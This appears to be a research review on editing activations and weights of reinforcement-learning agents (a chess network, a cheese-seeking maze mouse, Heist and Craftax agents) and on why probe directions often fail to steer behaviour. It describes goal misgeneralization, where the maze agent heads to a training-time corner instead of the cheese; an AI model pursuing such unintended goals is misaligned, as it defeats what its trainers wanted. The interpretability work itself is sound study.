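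Suppose A has a value of 0.5, B has a value of 0.6, and the policy is a softmax over these values with temperature 0.1. Leela then chooses A 27% of the time, and the average value is 0.57. The table shows what might happen if the experimenter raises the signal for A by 0.3.

| What the signal is | Probability of A | Value output | Decoded future moves and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation that both heads use | Rises to 88% | Rises to 0.78 | No change |
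| An evaluation that only the value head uses | Stays at 27% | Rises to 0.65 | No change |
| A trace of the chosen move | Rises | No rise | No change |
| A belief that A leads to checkmate | Rises | Rises | A checkmate appears |

The last column is needed because a false belief about checkmate would change both outputs in the same direction as a changed evaluation would. The experimenter would also need to compare any disagreement between the outputs with how much they normally disagree. Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head gives a draw a higher probability than its own estimates one move later imply, by 6.2 percentage points in puzzles the policy head fails and 8.0 points in puzzles it solves.

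The experimenter should then run the tree search. An edit in the starting position alone would raise A's prior probability, so the search would try A sooner. But it would evaluate the later positions without the edit, and should return to B if B is better. To raise the search's estimate of A, the experimenter would have to apply the edit in every position that follows A, raising the value when Leela is to move and lowering it when the opponent is. The search should then choose A, because its selection formula uses these values. This would confirm that the edit changes Leela's evaluation, but only the run without search can show whether the policy head uses that evaluation.

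Even if the policy head switched to A, the network might be using the edited signal as a forecast of the result to help it win. Reversing the signal for every line would be a harder test. If the network then began to find difficult moves that force its own defeat, the reversal would have redirected its skill to a new outcome. Bad play alone would not show this, since almost any damage to the network can cause it.

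A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that alters a chess network's evaluation of one line and then measures the effect on the policy head, the value head and the move chosen by search. Researchers have steered chess networks in other ways. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the policy output changes almost linearly with how strongly a feature is edited. For ten features chosen at random from the 100 most significant, the correlation between edit strength and policy output averaged about 0.96 in absolute value. This makes small edits easier to calibrate, but doesn't show that any of those features represents an evaluation.

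*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) fits edits to a Leela network on puzzles involving forks, pins and skewers, three common tactics for winning material. The fitting procedure rewards the network for choosing the correct move, so an edit can succeed without affecting how the network evaluates the position.

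## Can maze agents be redirected by editing their activations?

An agent's path through a maze shows where it is going, so an experimenter can tell whether an edit to its activations has changed its destination or only made it navigate badly. Researchers have studied a cheese-seeking mouse most closely in this way.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the agent with PPO on randomly generated mazes, following an idea by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Each episode ended with a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first version, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere. The first version ignored it and went to the top-right corner. Versions trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but they still showed some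 tendency to go to the corner until the region was quite large. Researchers still use variants of this task, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, examines the version trained on the 5×5 region and grew out of Turner's post of the same name. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which combine information only from neighboring parts of an image. It receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in four directions or standing still. It has no memory, so the experimenters had to repeat each edit at every step. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the mouse's paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner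 split partway, at what the researchers call the decision square.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the 5×5 region. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to succeed when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner or closer to the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line.

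Straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter to an agent that simply takes the quickest route there. The evidence that it does matter is fairly thin, since leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect was zero or reversed in 4 of the 13 networks compared. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered much more, and without it the accuracy fell to 75.9%. The same cheese therefore attracts the mouse more strongly in some places than in others, which complicates measuring how much the mouse values it.

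The corner attracts the mouse even when there is no cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the mouse moved up, toward the corner, with a probability of more than 80%. In another maze, where the path to the corner first led left, it moved left with a probability of 96%, so it was not simply moving up regardless of the maze. They also tested whether the mouse goes to the corner only as a way to reach the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should move toward the cheese, but in the maze they tried, the probability of such a move was below 10%. These results come from single mazes, but they suggest that the corner is a separate goal from the cheese.

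### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 map of the maze, for 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose positive activations moved whenever the cheese did. One of the 11 is channel 55, which CatGoddess and Turner disagreed about.

To test what these channels do, the researchers patched in activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, patching from a maze with different walls but cheese in the same place should change nothing, while patching from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These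 channels therefore mainly contribute the cheese's location to the decision, but the 11% shows that they also carry something else, perhaps about the walls.

A second check compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random, this time by measuring how much the action probabilities changed on average over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Patched channels | From a maze with cheese in the same place | From a maze with cheese in a random place |
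|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made the patch more disruptive only for the 11 cheese-tracking channels. The difference was smaller than Mini and colleagues expected. The average may hide larger effects, since many squares lie in corridors where only one direction makes sense, so a big change at a single fork adds little to the average. The 11 channels may also influence the actions more than most channels do, which would make patching them more disruptive whether or not the cheese moved.

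The patched mouse kept its usual bias toward the corner. It went to the patched cheese location when that was near the corner, but tended to ignore a distant one and go to the corner, as it often does with real cheese. The later layers apparently processed the patched location much like a real one. A value signal could be a forecast, a belief about position, a trace of a move or an evaluation, and this result fits a belief about position. A changed forecast would not have altered the destination, and a higher value for cheese would not have sent the mouse to a place that had none.

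### Setting a single activation

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse without a second maze. They set one of the 32,768 activations, at a chosen position in channel 55, to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. They chose 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze.

Some places were much harder to target than others. In the comments on the original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The paper replaced such guesses with a measure called the normalized path probability. For a target that is t moves away, it is

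P = (π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₜ|sₜ))^(1/t)

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 13×13 mazes and edited the network's activations to steer the agent to each open square in turn. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy assigned to the moves on the direct path to the target square. The average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set an activation to +1.0 in all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

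These figures are geometric means of the move probabilities along a path, not success rates. Suppose a path has ten moves. Nine lead along corridors and have a probability of 95% each, and the tenth is a turn at a fork that the mouse takes only 1% of the time. The product is 0.95⁹ × 0.01 = 0.0063, and its tenth root is 0.60. The mouse would almost never reach the target, even though the score is close to 0.647.

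Comparing the same target with and without the edit is more informative. A version of the edit that used seven of the channels raised the average score for targets however far they were from the mouse's usual path to the corner. But the score with the edit still fell from about 0.9 for targets on that path to less than 0.3 for targets 25 steps away.

The edited activation could represent either where the cheese is or how much a place is worth going to. Cheese was the only source of reward in training, so the place worth going to was always where the cheese was. The activation didn't represent a single chosen move, because the mouse turned in different directions on its way to the target. It also didn't represent the value of cheese, because the target stayed the same wherever the cheese was.

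Devaluation might separate the two explanations. An experimenter could retrain the mouse to avoid cheese and then set the activation in channel 55 again. The mouse should avoid the marked place if the edit creates a false belief that cheese is there, but still approach it if the edit makes the place itself attractive. Mini and colleagues report no test of this kind. A false belief about the cheese's position remains the simpler explanation, since the channel's activations follow the cheese and the rest of the network responds to them as it does to cheese.

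### The cheese vector

The team's first successful edit did not involve single channels. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square. The difference between the two sets of activations is what they call the cheese vector:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

The experimenters subtracted this vector from the activations at every step while the cheese stayed in the maze image. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese. Replacing the vector with random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so general damage alone does not explain the effect.

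There is an obvious objection. On the starting square, taking away the difference that the cheese makes leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese:

h(with cheese) − v = h(without cheese)

The network then has to behave as if the cheese were gone. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* replies that the equation no longer holds once the mouse has moved, because the activations also depend on the mouse's position. This is true, but it may not matter much, because in a convolutional network the mouse's position mainly affects the activations near the mouse. While the mouse is far from the cheese, subtracting the vector should come close to deleting the cheese from the picture.

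A commenter on the post was fairly sure that the subtraction hides the cheese from the network. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would trivially do this, and the commenter expected the same at later layers as long as the network was still decoding the image. If the subtraction stopped working at some layer, that would suggest the network had begun to plan its moves there.

Grietzer had come up with a similar hypothesis while working on the project. The hypothesis also explains the puzzling result that adding the cheese vector has almost no effect. If the vector means "there is cheese at this spot", adding it gives the network information it already has. The hypothesis also predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same place, even if the walls differ. The team found that it does, provided the cheese is within about two squares of its original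 position. Otherwise, the vector usually did nothing.

The most direct test compares subtracting the vector with removing the cheese. In many mazes, the mouse behaved identically in both cases, but in a few it did not. Mini and colleagues therefore describe hiding the cheese as an important approximation to what subtracting the vector does, but not a complete explanation.

If subtracting the vector made the mouse value cheese less, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding the vector should have made the mouse take longer detours for cheese. Neither happened, so subtraction seems to change the mouse's belief about whether there is cheese in a particular place. A mouse that no longer wants cheese and one that doesn't detect it take the same path, so only the results of transferring the vector between mazes and adding it distinguish the two explanations.

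In a follow-up post, Turner reports that the method worked for every version of the agent that ever went out of its way to get cheese. The effect was ambiguous for the version trained on the 2×2 region, which rarely did so, and less clean for the 14×14 version.

### The top-right vector

The same post introduces a vector that draws the mouse toward the top-right corner. Walls block the extreme top-right square in some mazes, and the team had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when the reachable squares extended further into the corner. Turner therefore opened a path to the extreme corner of a maze, leaving the cheese in place, and recorded the activations with the mouse on its starting square. Subtracting the original maze's activations from these gave the vector.

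In one maze, the unedited mouse usually ended up in a dead end short of the top-right corner. With the top-right vector added, it went all the way to the corner. Adding half the vector had only a small effect, while adding 20 times the vector made moves down or left much more likely throughout the maze. In a test on 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector raised the probability of moving toward the corner at the decision square. When they also subtracted the cheese vector, the effects of both edits appeared together. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

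Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the vector raises that priority. This would change what an outcome is worth to the agent, and the effect on the decision square is consistent with such a change. But they made the vector by opening a path in the maze, so it may instead cause the network to act as if such a path existed. The mouse would then be more likely to go to the corner even if it liked the corner no more than before.

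The two explanations imply different results in other mazes. If the vector makes the corner a higher priority, it should send the mouse to the corner of any maze. The vector did transfer this way in several mazes. But when Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse walked competently to the middle. The network always receives a picture of the same size, with padding around small mazes. If the small maze was centered in its picture, its top-right corner would have been near the center of the large maze, and the mouse would have gone to where the corner used to be. The mouse would behave this way if the vector edited a location, as when an experimenter changes the apple's stored position.

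The failure of subtraction is also evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that the vector raises and lowers a priority. This network often sets negative values to zero, so increasing a signal can have an effect even if decreasing it has none.

### Where the pull to the corner shows up

A later analysis of the same network examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network computes its action probabilities. It compared mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. In channel 121, the activations summed to about 36 when the path led up, but to no more than 10.4 in rotated versions of these mazes where the path led in another direction. Other channels responded to other directions.

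These channels reliably indicate the direction of the cheese only in mazes like those used in training. Channel 73 is the counterpart of channel 121 for moves to the right. When its activations added up to more than 30 at a decision square, the cheese lay to the right in 98% of the training-like mazes, and the mouse went right. When the total was equally high but the cheese was outside the 5×5 region, the path to the cheese led right in only 33% of mazes. In most of the others, the path to the corner led right. The mouse still went right in 98% of all these mazes.

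The channel is active when the mouse is about to go right, whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, so it reflects the chosen move rather than the destination. By this layer, the network has apparently already combined the influences of the cheese and the corner into a direction.

An intervention on channel 121 supports this. The experimenter put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and set the whole channel to zero, which raised the share of mazes where the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so removing an upward push should help it even if the edit doesn't make it more drawn to the cheese. If the cheese were at the top left, the same edit should make the mouse find it less often.

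### An agent with several targets

With only one object in the maze, an experimenter can't easily distinguish a change in the mouse's goal from a change in where it goes. A 2026 study therefore used Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locked doors blocking its way to a gem. The researcher trained a smaller network than the mouse's, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, until it had mastered the game.

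The first experiment recorded the network's activations as the agent walked down a T-shaped maze to an object. At every step, the researcher swapped the object for each of the others while keeping the rest of the picture the same. The mouse's network had separate channels for cheese, but in this network the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. During a walk, the activations for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers.

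This suggested that changing the overall level might change the target. To test this, the researcher placed one object in each arm of a cross-shaped maze, where the agent could reach any of them directly, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. Without the edit, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time, even though the maze had no locks.

| Layer | Number added | Object collected first |
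|---|---|---|
| Late (conv4a) | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Late (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

A suitable offset in the first layer sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time. Extreme offsets made the agent more likely to collect nothing, but it could still navigate the maze.

The offset changed the agent's choice, so it can't have acted as an equal bonus for all four objects. An equal bonus would have canceled out, as it does in Q-learning. The researcher followed the activations through whole episodes and found a better explanation: strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to nearly zero. In one channel of the late layer, the average rose from −12.6 at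 the start of an episode to −0.8 after the agent collected the objects.

A positive offset makes the activations resemble those from later in an episode, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one. On this account, the agent still follows the order blue, green, red, gem, and the edit changes only where the agent believes it is in that order. The offset then changes a factual belief, like one about the position of an apple, rather than the value the agent places on a green key.

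The explanation fits the results well for the green key but less well for the red one. A larger positive offset should resemble an even later stage and send the agent to the red key and then to the gem. In the late layer, the agent instead went to the red key after a negative offset, which should resemble an earlier stage, and it almost never went to the gem first. The researcher has no firm explanation for this.

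Mazes with locks could test whether the agent now prefers the green key or acts as if it had already used the blue one. If the green key lay behind the blue lock, an agent that valued the green key most would still fetch the blue key first, to open the lock. An agent that acted as if it had already used the blue key should head straight for the closed lock. The study reports the effect of the offsets only in mazes without locks.

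### Blanking out parts of the maze

If negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit, removing them from a place should keep the agent away from it. The researcher set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, even though it could still walk anywhere and the picture it received had not changed.

When the researcher then shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the blanked-out arms, whichever objects they contained. If the edit had lowered the worth of the blue key, the agent should have avoided the key's new arm rather than its old one. The result again fits a changed belief about location, here that an arm has nothing left to collect. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out every time, and leaving out just one of the 13 lowered the success rate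 by up to 25%.

In a further experiment, the researcher edited a single location in one channel and found that different values could draw the agent to different objects, including a key. But most of the edits that worked used values above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researcher cautions that such edits exploit structure in the network's weights and don't reproduce how the network normally picks a target. The experimenters had also tuned the +5.5 in channel 55 for its effect. Zero, by contrast, is a common activation in the Heist network, so the blanking experiment is better evidence about how the agent normally works.

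Objects do not seem to share channels just because of how the network packs its information. Sparse autoencoders trained on two layers could have separated the objects into different features, but single features also drew the agent to different objects at different levels. Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network, and the details of individual channels changed during training.

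### Changing a preference while the picture stays the same

The cheese vector and the top-right vector are each the difference between the network's activations on two pictures. In a network without memory, the activations depend only on the current picture, so two identical pictures would give a difference of zero. The experimenter therefore has to change something in the maze, such as the cheese or a wall, and the vector is likely to reflect that change.

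*Policy Gradient Steering* shows a limit on changing an agent's preference by adding activation differences. It trained an agent in a small gridworld with an upper and a lower route to the same goal. The agent took the upper route with a probability of 0.43. After adding the difference between the average activations of successful runs along each route, the probability was 0.41, no better than before. At the fork, the agent sees the same picture and has the same activations h whether it is about to go up or down, so the difference there is h − h = 0. The averages differ only because of what the agent encounters after it has chosen.

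The paper's own method starts from the actions. It computes

v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a|o)

Here G is the return under a new reward that favors the upper route, b is a baseline, and o is the observed picture. The last term is the direction in which changing h would make the chosen action, a, more probable. At the fork, this direction differs between the two routes even though h is the same. Adding the resulting vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, compared with 0.86 after retraining the network. The average path grew from 4.36 to 4.54 steps, so the agent still walked efficiently.

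In this experiment, the agent changed its route while its observation and destination stayed the same, so a false belief about the goal's position doesn't explain the result. But the method rewards moves that lead along the upper route, and the vector may only make those moves more probable. Mirroring the maze, so that the favored route requires the opposite first move, could test whether the agent had come to value the upper route. If the vector only made particular moves more probable, the agent would then take the wrong route.

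### Changing the weights instead

*Searching for Goals* tried to find a goal representation in a more capable agent and failed. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Unlike the mouse, it has a memory of past observations. Probes on its activations could identify which of several likely subgoals it was pursuing, but probes on the raw observation alone were just as accurate. Steering the agent with the directions the probes found did not make it pursue other goals.

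Editing the network's weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for only killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

This weight transfer comes closer than any of the activation edits to changing how much an outcome is worth to an agent. The agent received no false information about where the cows were, and it pursued them with skills it already had. But the post's author thinks the transferred weights probably strengthen immediate associations, such as approaching a nearby cow, and finds no sign of a common mechanism that could be redirected to an arbitrary goal. Such associations may make certain moves more likely even if the agent has no representation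 of what a cow is worth.

No activation edit in these experiments clearly changed how much the agent valued an outcome. Another agent by Langosco and colleagues would be a good subject for such an edit. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so color mattered more to it than shape. An experimenter could try to raise the value of the red line alone and then swap the two objects. If the edit had changed how much the agent valued the line, the agent would go to the line in its new position.

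## Why can a decoded goal or value fail to steer behavior?

Researchers who want to edit a value or goal usually look for it with a probe, then push the activations along the direction the probe reads. In one project on game-playing agents, the probe found something other than value. In another, the probe was accurate, but pushing along its direction did not change what the agent pursued.

### Looking for value in Pong agents

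In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used PPO to train agents to play the two-player game Pong. They focused on an agent with separate policy and value networks, so any value signal in its policy network must have come from learning to act, not from learning to predict returns.

Their probe learned without labels. It adapted contrast-consistent search, a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which finds a direction for truth in a language model by comparing pairs of opposite statements. In Pong, a pair consists of the same moment seen by each player. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the probe's readings v₁ and v₂ should satisfy

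v₁ = −v₂

The consistency loss penalizes pairs of readings that violate this equation. Readings of 0.6 and −0.6 satisfy it, but so do two readings of 0, which are uninformative. A second term in the loss therefore penalizes readings near zero.

The probe found directions resembling value in the late layers of the critic, but only with certain versions of the second term. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Changing the weight of the second term didn't help much.

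Ball position satisfies the equation as well as value does. If the ball is on the first player's side, a probe for "the ball is on my side" can read 1 for that player and −1 for the other. Value may even have fit less well, because the critic's estimates were about even for most positions until the ball had passed a player, and the second term penalizes readings near zero. Value is probably more prominent in the critic's late layers, because they have to produce the value output.

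*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition used by contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding what a model knows from its activations. In experiments on language models, probes trained this way often found whatever feature was most prominent instead of what the model knew. The method may have worked originally because truth happened to be prominent in the activations it was tested on.

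When Dumas and colleagues instead trained probes with the critic's outputs as labels, they could also find value in the policy network. This is weak evidence that the policy represents value, since they did not measure how accurate the probes were. The critic's estimate changed mainly when the ball passed a player, so a probe that only detected a ball behind the paddle would match it well. A commenter suggested constructing positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should. The project also didn't edit any activations, so it didn't test whether the policy uses what the probes found.

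Robert Klassert, a member of the team, proposed fitting probes to actual rewards in games without an opponent. The commenter thought this would be cheating. A probe fitted to actual returns learns to predict what will happen, which may differ from what the agent expects. If the agent overrates a position, fitting trains the probe to predict the lower actual return instead of the agent's estimate.

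### Looking for goals in a survival game

In *Searching for Goals*, probes on the activations of a Craftax agent, a transformer trained for a billion steps, identified its subgoals no more accurately than probes on the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory usually make its next step clear, so a probe can predict the subgoal from that information without detecting a representation of the subgoal in the agent.

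The post concludes that the agent does not seem to represent these goals explicitly. The comparison with raw observations doesn't establish this, because an agent that did store its current goal could produce the same tie. A better test would use situations where two subgoals are equally sensible and only the agent's memory determines which one it pursues. A probe on the current observation should then do no better than guessing.

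Failed steering is stronger evidence against a goal representation, but it tests only the directions that the probes found. In other agents, decoded representations can also steer behavior. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and showed through interventions that these plans affect its actions.

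Steering failed in the Craftax agent, but transferring a small share of the weights from retrained copies worked. The researchers had trained each copy for 50 million more steps on a new reward, such as one for crafting torches or building bridges across water, while penalizing large changes to the weights.

Retraining keeps a change to the weights if it leads to more reward, so it selects changes by their effect on behavior. Fitting a probe selects a direction by how well it predicts a label, without testing how shifting the agent's activations along that direction affects what the agent does.

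### Why the best reading direction can be a poor push

Suppose one layer of an agent has two units. The first adds up the value of the state, which is 0 or 1, and the brightness of the picture, which is 0 or 4. The second contains half the brightness. The four possible states are then (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 2) and (5, 2). The first unit alone is a poor guide to value, because a bad state in a bright picture gives 4 and a good state in a dark one gives 1. A probe can remove the brightness by computing

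ŷ = h₁ − 2h₂

which gives the correct value in all four states. The average activations are (3, 1) in good states and (2, 1) in bad ones, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is (0.45, −0.89). Most of it lies along the second unit, which contains no information about value.

A push's effect on behavior depends on what the later layers read. The table compares a policy that responds to the first unit with one that subtracts the brightness, as the probe does.

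| Push of length 1 | Change in the probe's reading | Effect on a policy that reads h₁ | Effect on a policy that reads h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Probe direction (0.45, −0.89) | +2.24 | +0.45 | +2.24 |

With the first policy, steering along the probe's direction more than doubles the change in the probe's reading but has less than half the effect on behavior. So a large change in the reading is not evidence that the steering worked.

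Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, examined which directions work best in practice. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and computed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for irrelevant variation, as the probe in the example does for brightness. A very large λ gives Δμ itself. The comparison used strengths at which every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount, so that no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

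The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher reading than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. The direction that steered best was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

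The result for sentiment was less clear. The best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. But probing used long excerpts from reviews, while steering used short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models. The result for truthfulness in Google's Gemma also depended on the prompt. Without an instruction before the question, Δμ steered much less well, and a direction near the best probe had 1.3 times the effect of Δμ.

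They also derived a simple prediction, which assumes that behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ:

S(w)/S(Δμ) ≈ (a_w/a_Δμ) · cos(w, Δμ)

S is the steering effect, and a is the push strength at which a direction reaches the side-effect limit. Near the best probe, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for Δμ. In the two-unit example, where the cosine is 0.45, pushing 1.4 times as hard as along Δμ would produce only 63% of its steering effect.

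The formula predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but its individual values were less accurate. For truthfulness near the best probe, it predicted 33% in both Qwen and Gemma, but the measured values were 25% and 64%. Its predictions for sentiment were too low in all three models, so the part of the push that doesn't lie along Δμ must also have some effect.

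### Probes that read directions the network ignores

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a more extreme failure. They divided the activations into uncorrelated directions and derived the weight that a linear probe gives to each:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is 0 for an ordinary least-squares probe and positive for ridge regression. Suppose the target has a variance of 1. One direction, which the network uses, has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 0.5. Another, which the network does not use, has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance with the target of 0.001, perhaps by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction, although that direction accounts for only 1% of the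 variation in the target. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01.

They tested this by having the language model Llama-2-7B complete sentences stating when a person was born. They trained probes for the birth year on 8,000 prompts, then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person to another and checked whether the predicted decade moved to that of the second person. They compared this with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer.

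| Direction | Angle to the trained direction | Squared error after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 84.7° | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 26.3° | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0° | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe had no useful effect, since its error of 13.7 is the same as with no patch. Testing it on new prompts would have suggested a problem, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on prompts it had not seen. The same kind of test gave no warning in a second experiment, on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process. There, the ordinary probe predicted new examples better than the ridge probe, yet pushing along its direction had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions, not by accuracy.

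*Searching for Goals* tried to steer the agent only along the directions of its linear probes, and failed. A goal signal may still lie along a direction the probes missed. Repeating the experiment with difference-of-means directions and ridge probes would be an easy way to check.

### Activations outside their normal range

The opposite error is to conclude that a network uses a representation because an edit had the expected effect, when the edit worked for another reason. This can happen when an edit creates activations that never occur otherwise. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units normally stay within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Copying the first unit's activation from the normal state (1, 0) into the normal state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which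 is abnormal because it is about 1.41 from (0, 0).

They found such shifts with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and patching along a difference of means. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that normally play no role. Many of the successful edits to single activations in the Heist agent carry this risk because they used values above the 99.9th percentile.

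An obvious control is to measure how far an edited activation is from normal ones. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this control in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an edit pushed later layers into an unusual state. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to determine exactly which edits had depended on them.

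In a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest normal activation was a poor indicator of which edits succeeded through a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). These edits tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were.

Testing later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each unit in those layers within the range it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their ranges. It mostly failed in the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.70.

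In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on units outside their normal ranges, so standard edits seem fairly safe from this problem. But checking for out-of-range units caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each unit was within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, so such cases could be common and go undetected.

### The dispute over subspace patching

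A patch can also activate a dormant pathway when a researcher replaces only one direction in the activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output normally depends on the input only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch the x = 1 run with activations from the x = 5 run along the direction (1, 1, 0). The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit from the x = 5 run would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. It works because the first unit differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction uses that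 difference to change the second unit, which affects the output.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model that can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search to train two directions to make the model output John, one in an MLP layer (one of the blocks that process each word separately) and one in the residual stream. To test each direction, they removed the part that the next weights map to zero and patched along the rest. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the two names are equally likely.

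| Patch | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching a single direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output was removed. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but they regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

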